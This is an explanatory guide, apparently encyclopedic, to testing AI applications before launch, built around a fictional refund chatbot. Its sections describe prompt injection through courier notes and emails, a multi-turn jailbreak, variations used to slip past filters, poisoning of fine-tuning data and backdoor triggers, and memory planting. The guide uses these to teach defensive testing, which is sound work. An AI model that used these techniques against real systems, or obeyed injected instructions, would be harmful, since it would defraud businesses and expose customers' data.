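# Testing AI applications before launch: penetration tests, business requirements and data poisoning

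## What is tested before an AI application is launched?

An AI application, such as a customer-service chatbot or coding assistant, combines an AI model with instructions, data, tools and ordinary software. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which has learned from large amounts of text to produce text and, in many products, also chooses actions. Before releasing the application, an organisation can attack it to find security gaps, check that it does the work the business needs, and look for signs that someone has tampered with the model or its data.

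The organisation doing this testing often did not make the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an industry in which a small number of general-purpose models support a wide range of applications, and separate companies may collect the data, train the model and build the product. Pretraining is the large first stage of training, on general data, and fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. A company that builds an application typically does no pretraining, may do some fine-tuning, and puts together everything around the model.

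### The parts of an application

A fictional retailer wants an assistant to handle refund requests. It buys access to a supplier's LLM and fine-tunes the model on 20,000 past support conversations. The assistant answers from the retailer's policy documents and can issue refunds of up to 200 euros without human approval.

| Part | In the refund assistant | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's LLM after fine-tuning | The supplier, the retailer, and anyone who can slip text into the training data |
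| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the customer's messages | The retailer |
| Knowledge base | The policy documents that the application searches | Staff who edit the documents, and anyone who gains access to them |
| Tools | Order lookup and refund payment | The retailer's engineers |
| Ordinary software | Web page, login, order database, and the code that carries out the model's requests | The retailer's engineers and the makers of the software they reuse |

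Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. Ordinary software searches the knowledge base for passages about damaged goods and combines them with the system prompt and the customer's message into one text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model processes this text and generates either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a request for other software to carry out an action or fetch information, such as the order details. The software adds the result to the text and the model continues from there. After a few rounds, the model may request a payment of 35 euros. An application in which the model takes actions over several steps like this is called an agent.

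An LLM application's instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, as text, so a sentence in a document can work as an instruction. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of LLM applications to this shared channel. The flaw resembles the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command.

### Why the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another

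The retailer might also use the supplier's model to draft product descriptions, with an editor reading every draft. Customers cannot write to this model and it has no tools, so its worst likely output is a bad paragraph, which the editor deletes. The refund assistant, by contrast, receives messages from strangers all day and can move money.

It also matters where the 200-euro limit is enforced. If the payment code refuses larger amounts, no message to the model can produce a single refund of 5,000 euros, though 25 refunds of 200 euros might still get through. If the limit is only a sentence in the system prompt, a customer can remove it by getting the model to disregard that sentence. *AI security testing*, part of the AI Exchange, an online guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), states that controls that exist only in the prompt do not hold against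 injected instructions. It therefore recommends bypassing the model and sending crafted tool calls directly to the software that should block them.

The product's purpose determines which failures matter. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency, compares a maker of aerospace parts with a social media companion chatbot. The manufacturer may not worry about hateful content, but a wrong technical figure could be a safety problem. For the companion, an occasional invented fact is acceptable but hateful content is not. The paper also mentions a refund chatbot whose owner may want it to decline any conversation about self-harm, for liability reasons. If the chatbot gave a safe and kind answer instead, a general-purpose safety filter would pass it, but the owner would count it as a failure.

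Building a model into an application can also change how the model itself behaves. Goh and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training, and other work in which small changes to a system prompt had the same effect. Fine-tuning on the retailer's 20,000 ordinary support conversations could therefore weaken the model's safety training even without an attacker.

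Retrieval, which gives a model documents to work from, can make its answers less safe, a surprising result because trustworthy documents ought to improve them. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) compared models with and without retrieval. A substantial portion of the queries that led to unsafe answers without retrieval still did so with it, and retrieval also introduced new unsafe answers. The cause is less clear. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) examines whether the decline in safety comes from unsafe information in the documents or from a shift in context that can occur even when the documents are safe. It also checks whether different LLM judges, which are language models that grade the tested system's outputs, agree on what counts as harmful.

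The supplier's own safety tests can still help the retailer choose a model. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, the ranking of models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same after the researchers added retrieval, with one outlier, so a model that does well without retrieval is a sensible choice. But retrieval adds new unsafe answers, so the retailer has to measure how often its own finished assistant gives unsafe answers and cannot infer this from the ranking or the supplier's test scores. When Goh and colleagues tested two public-facing chatbots against their agency's benchmark, the chatbots gave notably different responses, which the team attributed to configuration and context.

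### Data poisoning and prompt injection

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. For instance, an attacker might open dozens of support tickets with the retailer, hoping that the conversations end up among the 20,000 used for fine-tuning.

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the chat, and indirect when the instructions are in content the model reads, such as an email or a retrieved document.

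Unlike injection, which changes only the model's input, poisoning changes the trained model. If the retailer deletes an email containing an injection, the next conversation is unaffected unless the application has stored something from the email. Deleting poisoned data after training does not undo its effect on the model, which remains altered in every conversation. Poisoning can also be hard to notice, because it can teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain input, called the trigger, is present. A backdoored refund assistant could treat every customer correctly except those who use a particular odd phrase.

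OWASP's 2026 list of the main security risks for LLM applications ranks prompt injection first and data and model poisoning fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection ranks first even though relatively few incidents have been recorded.

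### Three testing strategies

OWASP divides the security testing of an AI system into three strategies: conventional security testing, validation of the model against acceptance criteria, and simulated attacks on the model.

Conventional security testing looks for faults that any online service can have. For the refund assistant, a tester would try to open another customer's order by changing a number in a web address, or try to make the payment code accept a refund larger than the purchase. These tests hardly involve the LLM and are easy to neglect in an AI project, but they matter because a thief who can call the refund service directly doesn't need to trick the model.

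Validation checks the application against acceptance criteria, which are measurable conditions, set in advance, that it must meet for release. Testers assemble a set of inputs and the outputs they want. The retailer might take several hundred past refund requests, have experienced staff decide the right outcome for each, and require the assistant to match at least 95 per cent of those decisions. Most people would call this quality control, but OWASP also recommends it as a way to detect whether poisoning has permanently altered the model's behaviour. This works only if the test set triggers the altered behaviour. The tests would catch a model that had become too generous with refunds in general, but they would probably miss a backdoor, because nobody would have thought to include its trigger phrase.

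In simulated attacks, testers try to trick the refund assistant into refunding purchases that were never made or revealing a stranger's address. They also plant instructions in documents that it will retrieve. OWASP advises testers to keep the production filters and settings in place, since customers will use the whole system rather than the model alone. It also calls for tests of benign use alongside the attacks. An assistant that refused every refund would pass all the refund fraud tests, but it would be useless to customers with valid claims.

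How thorough these tests can be depends on what the testers can access. White-box testing uses the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and other internals, while black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs. If the supplier hosts the model, the retailer has white-box access to its own code but only black-box access to the model. This does not greatly limit simulated attacks by customers, because customers also have black-box access. It limits the search for a backdoor more, because some detection methods require access to the model's internals.

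### Penetration tests, red teaming, benchmarks and quality assurance

Practitioners' names for tests do not correspond exactly to these strategies. A penetration test usually means an authorised attack on a system, within an agreed scope, to find and demonstrate security weaknesses. Red teaming is broader. People or programs act as attackers or careless users to find harmful failures of any kind, including an offensive reply that breaches no security boundary. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems or versions. Quality assurance checks that a product meets its requirements, and includes validation against acceptance criteria.

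The use of "red teaming" and "penetration testing" varies a lot, though. Security staff confused the two even before AI, and IBM, whose X-Force Red team attacks systems for clients, doesn't expect a consensus soon. OWASP uses "pentesting" as another name for conventional security testing, but later on the same page it describes penetration tests that begin with prompt injection against an agent's model.

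"Red teaming" is the looser of the two terms. It came from military war games into cybersecurity, where it has the fairly settled meaning of skilled attackers trying to get into a particular target, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At a CSET workshop on AI testing, participants generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, but CSET notes that some practitioners disagree even with that. *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, from the security company HackerOne, reserves the term for humans attacking AI-powered applications and assigns jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its own restrictions) mostly to safety research. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Microsoft Research, counts jailbreaking as red teaming and uses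 it as the main example. Usage also varies within OWASP, whose AI Exchange covers only red teaming for security, while the manual announced on its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page also covers safety and robustness.

Practitioners' descriptions of red-teaming vary in the same way. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners in China for *Organization Matters*. A tester at an outsourcing firm described the job as simulating hackers, an in-house tester spoke of evaluating how systems and users react, and a risk-management expert compared it to content moderation. The sample is small and from one country, but it is enough to show that a supplier's claim to have "red-teamed" a product conveys little unless the supplier also says who attacked what, and with which goal.

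### Why the result is a rate

One well-chosen test can show whether the 200-euro check in the payment code works. The model needs repeated tests because an LLM usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message can bring a correct refusal on one run and an unjustified refund on the next. OWASP therefore tells testers to run each attack several times and report how often it works, "not single pass/fail".

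Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate means little unless they also state how they count attempts. If an attack works once in ten tries, they can report one success in ten or simply report that the attack succeeded. A person or program also has to judge which attempts succeeded, and Chouldechova and colleagues stress that this judge is often a highly imperfect stand-in for the testers' intended definition of harm.

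Low success rates can still matter. Suppose an attack on the refund assistant works 2 per cent of the time. A single test run will miss it 98 times in 100, yet a fraudster who makes fifty independent attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one payout. As CSET points out, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there is none, even if every attempted attack fails.

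Someone at the retailer has to accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after fixes and safeguards. Goh and colleagues give no general passing score, because how much risk is tolerable depends on the organisation and the use. They add that an application with a poor score can still be launched if something outside the model, such as a login requirement, makes attacks less likely.

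## How does a penetration test of an AI application work?

A penetration test of an AI application follows much the same order as a test of any other online service. The testers get permission, work out how the system fits together, choose which harms to try to cause, and attack. They then show how far the damage could spread, report their findings, and repeat the attacks after the fixes to see whether they still work. The model complicates most of these steps because it takes instructions in ordinary language from several sources and may respond differently each time.

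OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. These phases also suit a penetration test. In July, when OWASP had released a draft for public comment, the security company NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to the manual, described what each phase contains.

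### Permission and scope

Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries, so the testers need written authorisation first. In the planning phase, they also agree objectives and rules of engagement with the client and assemble a team with the right skills. To test agents, OWASP recommends a team that includes both people who know machine learning and people who know how to attack systems.

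The retailer can authorise attacks on its own web page and refund service, but not on the supplier's servers, where the model runs, or on the bank that pays out the refunds. The testers therefore read the supplier's terms of use before they send thousands of hostile messages to the model, and they replace the bank with a dummy that records payments without making them. They work on a copy of the assistant with invented customers and orders. Everything else in the copy, including the model version and the filters, should match the planned release.

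The scope also determines what the test can miss. OWASP asks testers to set a minimum coverage in advance, stating which parts they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks, and to report any gaps as findings. If a report lists only the attacks that worked, the retailer can't tell a sound component from one that nobody tested.

### Mapping the refund assistant

During reconnaissance, testers gather information about the target's design, behaviour and defences. NeuralTrust gives the example of inferring a system's model family from how it refuses unsafe requests. An outside attacker would want to know this to pick attacks that already work on that family. The retailer could tell the testers which model it bought, leaving more of the budget for attacks, or withhold this to learn how much an outsider can find out.

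Testers then map the attack surface by recording every point where someone can reach or influence the system, along with its data flows, safeguards and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is where information or requests pass from a less trusted person or component to a more trusted one. In the refund assistant, the most obvious boundary is between the customer's message and the model.

Other boundaries are easier to overlook. Suppose customers can type a note for the courier at checkout, and the order lookup tool returns this note with the order. A stranger's text then reaches the model as a tool result, which the developers may have treated as the retailer's own data. There is another boundary between the model and the refund service, and another around the internal page where staff edit the system prompt.

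Before attacking, the testers check that the controls work in normal use. They might pose as an honest customer who asks for a 250-euro refund, which the assistant should pass to a human. OWASP recommends this step because otherwise testers cannot tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

### Choosing which harms to aim for

Mapping even a small application reveals more possible attacks than anyone has time to try, so the testers have to decide who might attack, how, and how much harm it would do to the retailer. Security staff call this threat modelling. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, the red-teaming guide that OWASP (2025) released before the manual treats threat modelling as a key activity.

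In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published a scheme for describing attacks, in an account of more than 80 operations on over 100 of the company's generative AI products. The scheme divides an attack into an actor, a technique, a weakness and an impact. In one attack on the refund assistant, the actor is a customer with a real account, and the technique is to write instructions to the model in the courier note. The weakness is that the software passes the note to the model without marking it as untrusted text, and the impact is a refund for goods that the customer keeps. Separating the weakness from the impact helps because the same unmarked note would do little harm in an assistant that could only report delivery dates.

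Testers can choose techniques from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The catalogue gives techniques standard names, so testers can check which ones they have not tried and readers can compare reports from different firms. In OWASP's manual, testers produce a test plan by matching the attacks in such catalogues to the map of the system. However, ATLAS does not show which attacks would hurt the retailer's business most.

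### How the OWASP Top 10 ranks the risks

Many testers take their priorities from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose third version appeared on 4 August 2026. The ranks below come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, a company that sells security testing software. The examples apply the list to the refund assistant.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Example in the refund assistant |
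|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A courier note contains instructions to approve a refund |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply includes another customer's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant can refund any order in the shop, not only the current customer's |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A reused software package contains malicious code |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Planted support tickets alter the fine-tuned model |
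| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Someone sends messages designed to run up the bill for the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant gives the wrong deadline for returns |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | A customer extracts the system prompt |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The document search returns a confidential passage |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The web page runs code that appears in the model's reply |

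Earlier versions of OWASP's ranking were based on a vote by practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the security company ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read the records and that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The vote makes up three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data one quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that a single noisy year of data couldn't override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

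Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the vote, but it would not have made the list on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard", so few successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the risk.

This could be true, but it is hard to test, because a high count would also have justified first place. Companies presumably also work hard to prevent the disclosure of sensitive information, yet for that risk the incident record closely matches the vote. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them, which seems to conflict with the idea that defences are keeping the count down. Both claims can be true if the defences mostly limit what a model can do after an injection has worked, but then a low count is not evidence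 that models resist injection.

There are at least two other possible explanations for the low count. Criminals may seldom bother with prompt injection while stolen passwords are easier to use. Or the databases may miss it, since a vulnerability database mostly lists flaws in named software that many organisations run, and a trick that works on one retailer's chatbot would rarely get an entry. The incident count isn't enough to tell whether OWASP's explanation or one of these is right. Some of the sponsors that OWASP (2026) named when it announced its new resources also have a commercial interest, because they sell AI security products. Whether prompt injection ranks first or eleventh, the testers should try it on the refund assistant, because strangers can write to the assistant and it pays out money.

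Practitioners, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record. According to Invicti, this was the widest gap on the list. An assistant that gets the returns deadline wrong will pay unjustified refunds even without an attacker, and a penetration test would probably not reveal the error. Tests against acceptance criteria are better suited to finding it.

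Of the risks that rose, excessive agency has the strongest support, because the vote and the incident data both support ranking it high. It also fits OWASP's main advice for 2026, which is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks. A penetration test can check quite directly whether anything important breaks when the model is fooled.

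### Attacking the model's reasoning

OWASP divides penetration tests of agents into four layers: the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure, and the messages between agents.

In the reasoning layer, testers try to redirect the model through its input. They send instructions through the chat, the courier note and every other route on the map. They test single messages separately from long conversations, because a model that refuses a request in the first message may comply by the tenth. One technique in the manual's appendix, which NeuralTrust calls Echo Chamber, gets a model to refer back to its own earlier replies until its safeguards weaken. The red-teaming guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, also builds up gradually, from individual prompts to attacks on the entire system. Testers need a separate procedure to measure resistance to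 prompt injection.

Microsoft's team found that simple attacks often work as well as computed ones. A computed attack typically uses the model's weights to calculate an input that makes the model fail, which takes white-box access and a lot of computing power. A simple attack may be just a plausible story typed into the chat, so the retailer's testers can try it with only black-box access, and so can dishonest customers.

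Microsoft also argues for testing whole systems by imitating real attacks on the finished product, since safety benchmarks for the model alone don't test the rest of the product. The argument is sound, and the refund assistant illustrates it. But the account is limited as evidence because Microsoft was reporting on its own work and gave no failure rates. Readers can't tell how many operations found nothing serious, or how often the simple attacks failed where computed ones would have succeeded.

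### Sending a refund request past the model

The tool execution layer contains the software that carries out the model's requests, such as the refund service. The testers bypass the model when testing this layer, as OWASP advises.

The testers first hold an ordinary conversation about a broken kettle and record the resulting tool call, which might contain a customer number, an order number and an amount of 35 euros. They then write their own versions of this call and send them directly to the refund service.

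| Call sent to the refund service | What it means if the refund goes through |
|---|---|
| 5,000 euros on a valid order | The 200-euro limit exists only in the system prompt |
| 180 euros on an order worth 35 euros | The service does not compare the refund with the purchase price |
| 35 euros, twice, on the same order | The service does not check for earlier refunds |
| 35 euros on another customer's order | The service does not check whose order it is |
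| 35 euros without any login details | Anyone who finds the service's address can take money |

One direct call to the refund service, which is ordinary code, usually shows whether the refund limit is enforced. If the service pays out 5,000 euros, an amount above the limit, nothing enforces it, even if the assistant kept to the limit in chat tests. Failing to talk the assistant into the same refund would prove little. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

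This mistake is easy to make. The developer of the refund service may have assumed that only the assistant would call it, while the developer of the assistant put the limit in the system prompt and thought that was enough. OWASP's 2026 list also warns against relying on system prompts alone to enforce permissions or policy, as SC Media reports. The retailer can still mention the limit in the system prompt so that the assistant doesn't promise a customer 300 euros.

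The call for another customer's order tests a related principle. The penetration-testing firm Citadelo advises running tools with the rights of the person asking, so that an agent can never do more than that person could. The principle needs some adapting here, since customers can't issue refunds to themselves. In a reasonable version, the service accepts requests only for the logged-in customer's orders and takes the customer's identity from the login rather than from the model's tool call. Otherwise an attacker who controls the model's output could fill in another customer's number.

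Calling the refund service directly does not test whether a customer can get a refund by lying. If a customer lies about a broken kettle and the assistant requests a 35-euro refund, the service receives a valid call. Testers can measure how often the assistant accepts such lies only by attacking it through the conversation.

### Infrastructure and ordinary flaws

The infrastructure layer includes the servers, passwords, access keys and logs. Testers look for services that anyone on the internet can reach and for keys left in the web page's code. They also check whether an agent under attack could alter or suppress the log of its actions, because investigators would need that log.

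Many flaws in this layer have nothing to do with AI. In 2025, the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, a website where McDonald's franchisees use a chatbot to screen job applicants. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that they got into the system behind the chatbot by guessing the password "123456", which exposed 64 million records with names, email addresses and phone numbers. ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald's Job Applications at Risk* (2025) describes a second flaw, which let the researchers see other applicants' data by slightly changing an application's number.

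Paradox.ai, the company behind the chatbot, announced in 2019 that it had passed two well-known security audits. It said that the password belonged to a test account which its annual penetration tests had missed. It also said that nobody had used the account since 2019 except the two researchers, who viewed five chats containing candidates' information. The testers needed a complete list of accounts, including forgotten ones, before they began, because more attacks on the chatbot would not have helped.

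An ordinary flaw can also do more damage when it exposes an AI system. On 28 February 2026, an autonomous AI agent from the security start-up CodeWall broke into Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, which consultants use for research and client work. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the agent found 22 entry points that required no login and used SQL injection to get into the main database in less than two hours. The database held 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 confidential files. It also held 95 system prompts, which the agent could have overwritten.

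Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, said that this "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core", but considered the system prompts a new kind of danger. An attacker could have changed them to quietly alter the answers consultants received. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that the platform had 43,000 users. If the retailer kept the refund assistant's system prompt in its order database, a flaw in the order search could likewise let an attacker rewrite the assistant's instructions.

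The totals come from CodeWall, which sells automated security tests, so the scale of the exposure is less certain than the flaw itself. According to the timeline in CodeWall (2026), McKinsey closed all the open entry points on 2 March, a day after CodeWall reported them.

Broader figures on what penetration tests find also come largely from companies that sell the tests. Cobalt, one such company, broke down its 2024 findings in AI applications in its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025). SQL injection was the most common, at 19.4 per cent of findings, ahead of insecure handling of the model's output at 14.5 per cent and prompt injection at 11.5 per cent. Another 9.7 per cent were stored cross-site scripting, an old web flaw in which a site saves an attacker's code and later runs it in other visitors' browsers.

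These are shares of all findings, including trivial ones, so they don't show how many applications had each flaw or which flaws did the most harm. They also cover only Cobalt's clients. But they fit the McHire and Lilli cases, and they suggest that a retailer that tested only its assistant's conversations would miss much of what is wrong.

### Messages between agents

OWASP's last layer matters only when several agents work together. The refund assistant is a single agent, so the testers would record that the layer does not apply.

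That would change if the retailer added a second agent to check claims for fraud and send its verdict to the assistant. Testers would then try to forge an approval, alter a real verdict in transit, or plant instructions in a claim so that the fraud checker passed them to the assistant. The assistant might follow instructions from another agent that it would resist from a customer. As with the refund limit, the check is safest in ordinary code. The refund service could look up the fraud verdict itself before paying.

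### Persistence and impact

Once an attack works, the testers check whether its effects last and whether it could lead to anything worse. Suppose the assistant saves a short summary after each conversation and reads it when the customer returns. The testers would try to get a false statement into the summary, such as "a manager has approved future refunds", and then start a new conversation to see whether the assistant acts on it. They would also try to move from refunds to actions the assistant should never take, such as changing the bank details on an account.

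The impact assessment measures what the attack could do to the business. Testers need only enough evidence to convince the retailer, and copying the whole customer database would add unnecessary risk. One dummy payment of 5,000 euros proves that the limit is missing, and the records of two invented customers prove that the assistant can mix up accounts.

For agents, OWASP advises ranking findings by how much the agent can do on its own and whether the effect persists across sessions, can spread to other agents, and can be reversed. By these criteria, the missing refund limit is serious because the assistant issues refunds without human approval and the money may be hard to recover. A rude reply would rank much lower. The retailer decides separately who signs off on the remaining risk.

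### Reporting, fixing and retesting

A useful finding includes enough detail for someone else to repeat the attack. For the courier note, the report would give the model version, settings, exact steps and result, such as 14 unjustified refunds in 100 attempts. For the missing limit, it needs only the tool call and the service's response.

The two findings need different fixes. An engineer can put the limit into the refund service, perhaps in an afternoon. The courier note is harder to fix, because the retailer can't retrain the supplier's model to ignore every instruction a stranger might write. The retailer could stop sending the note to the model, since refund decisions rarely require it, or send refunds on orders with unusual notes to a human.

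Cobalt's figures suggest that clients leave many AI flaws open. Its *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* (2026) rates 32 per cent of findings in AI applications as high risk, against 12 per cent across all Cobalt's tests. Clients had fixed 38 per cent of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of application. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure, with two in three unresolved. The company's 2025 report put the share fixed at only 21 per cent, so the fix rate may be improving, although the periods behind the figures probably overlap.

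Cobalt attributes the low share mainly to flaws inside the models, which its clients often cannot repair themselves. Repair times in the 2025 report support this to some extent. The repairs that clients did make took 19 days on average, the shortest time for any type of test, as one would expect if clients fixed the easy flaws and left the rest. Cobalt sells testing, so it benefits from alarming numbers, and its customers may not be typical. But it gave the data behind the 2026 report to an outside research firm, the Cyentia Institute, for analysis.

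If nobody can repair the model, the remaining option is to limit what it can reach. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that permissions can be predictable even when the model isn't. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, agreed with the principle but worried that companies would respond by adding more and more approval steps. He argued that nobody can approve all of an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on every run, and that companies should put more effort into noticing and correcting failures quickly. The refund assistant probably needs both access limits and monitoring, since a limit on single payments still lets through small unjustified refunds, which the retailer would have to notice in its payment records.

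After the repairs, the testers repeat the attacks. To check the refund limit, they send the 5,000-euro call again, along with one for 200.01 euros and several smaller ones that add up to more than the limit. To check the courier note, they repeat the attack enough times to compare the new success rate with the old 14 per cent. They also try reworded notes, because a filter may block only the wording in the report.

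OWASP's manual also has the client turn each successful attack into a permanent automated test that runs whenever developers change the software, and add a rule that alerts staff if someone tries the attack on the live system. The retailer should also run these tests when the supplier updates the model, even if its own developers have changed nothing.

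## How is resistance to prompt injection measured?

A penetration test might find that an instruction hidden in a courier note causes an unjustified refund in 14 of 100 attempts. That figure covers only one attack. To measure how well the refund assistant resists prompt injection in general, testers need many different attacks, a reliable way to tell which ones worked, and a stated rule for counting them.

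### Why a model can treat an email as an instruction

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. LLMs have no equivalent, because a model receives everything as one sequence of word fragments called tokens. Developers put markers between the system prompt and a customer's email, but the markers are also tokens, and they affect the model only because it was trained to respond to them.

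*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) mentions earlier work that trained models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's request, and the user's request over text from tools. This training makes a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it only instills a learned tendency, which sometimes fails.

The refund assistant can't ignore every request in an email, either, because the retailer built it to act when a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model has to distinguish requests the customer is allowed to make from those they aren't, and both are written as ordinary sentences.

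### Testing with customer emails

Suppose the retailer lets the assistant answer refund requests that arrive by email. An OWASP test procedure covers direct injection through the chat window and indirect injection through content such as these emails.

The testers first collect known attacks from public repositories or from the set that comes with a testing tool. They check that the collection covers the main strategies, such as overriding earlier instructions or disguising text with an encoding. They set aside attacks whose success the retailer would tolerate, because including them would make the result less informative. For example, the retailer may not mind if the assistant writes a poem. The testers keep these attacks in case the retailer becomes less tolerant.

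Few attacks in a public collection mention refunds, so the testers rewrite them around harms that matter here, such as a refund for goods the customer keeps or the release of another customer's address. An assistant that refuses to explain how to pick a lock might still follow a planted instruction to issue a refund. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) similarly notes that the attack success rate for a banking chatbot can mislead if the attacks have nothing to do with banking.

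The testers then pair each attack with a way to detect success, so that most of the test can run automatically. For a refund attack, they check whether the refund service received a call for that order. To detect a leaked address, they give an invented customer an address that appears nowhere else and search every reply for it. One of OWASP's examples pairs a request for a phone number with a search for any series of digits, which would be too crude for the refund assistant because many of its replies contain an order number. In another example, which suits the refund assistant better, a support ticket contains a hidden instruction to fetch a password, and the detector looks for a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data out. Checks like these can't detect offensive replies, so an LLM judge or a person has to assess them.

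The attack should take the same route as a real email, so the testers send it to a test mailbox, where it passes through the spam filter, the software that extracts the text, and any injection detector. Pasting it into the chat window would skip all three. The testers also put attacks in forwarded messages and attachments, because an honest customer might forward a forged delivery notice without noticing the instructions inside it.

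If a filter blocks an attack, the testers vary it by swapping in synonyms, changing the format, or encoding the text. According to OWASP, testing these variations mainly measures how much effort an attacker needs. OWASP gives this measure little weight for severe harms because attackers can use the same tools to vary their attacks.

Repetition matters even for attacks that have already worked. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A tester who reran an attack only once after a repair could easily mistake a chance refusal for a fix.

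The next step is to judge the harm. Under OWASP's procedure, the application fails if the retailer cannot accept the harm, given how likely an attacker is to deliver the attack. That likelihood is high here because anyone can email the retailer, and testers should assume that attackers know every attack in the set. The retailer may still decide to accept an attack that works if refunds wait a day before payment and staff receive an alert within the hour.

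The testers rerun the set before launch and regularly afterwards, adding new attacks as they appear. They also send harmless emails that resemble attacks, to check that the filter is not too strict. For example, it should not block a customer who withdraws a claim by writing "please ignore my previous message, the kettle works after all."

### What the attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. An attempt could be one message, one conversation, or one scenario in which the attacker gets several tries. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the rate may differ from one test session to the next, so they suggest repeating the session to get an approximate value.

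Suppose the retailer's testers send 100 attack emails in each of four scenarios.

| Scenario | Successes in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts | Did any attempt work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for goods the customer keeps, attack in the email | 12 | 72% | Yes |
| Another customer's address, attack in the email | 3 | 26% | Yes |
| Refund on a stranger's order, attack in the email | 1 | 10% | Yes |
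| Refund for goods the customer keeps, attack in an attached receipt | 0 | 0% | No |
| All four | 16 in 400 (4%) | 27% on average | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The testers could truthfully report 4, 27 or 75 per cent from the same 400 emails. The middle column uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts. This calculation treats the observed rates as exact and the attempts as independent.

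The measured gap between two models can depend on whether a test counts successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition in which people attacked 13 models. Attempts succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. But participants succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37, which is less than a threefold difference.

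The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions. Participants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the responses, submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of the attempts but 12.8 per cent of the submissions.

The formula can also give the wrong result, because real attempts are rarely independent. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's published report on how it tested the model. Attacks on an agent that operated a computer screen succeeded about 18 per cent of the time on one attempt and nearly 80 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 18 per cent chance, at least one success would be almost certain after 30. The agent probably failed early in some scenarios and resisted almost every attempt in others. VentureBeat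 also reports from this system card that persistent attackers get past the defences more than half the time.

The retailer should choose the rule that matches the attacker it expects. The rate per attempt helps to estimate losses from many copied attacks. The best-of-many figure is a closer fit for a patient fraudster with many email accounts. If the retailer blocks a sender after three suspicious emails, the best-of-three figure is the relevant one.

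### Automated tools and human testers

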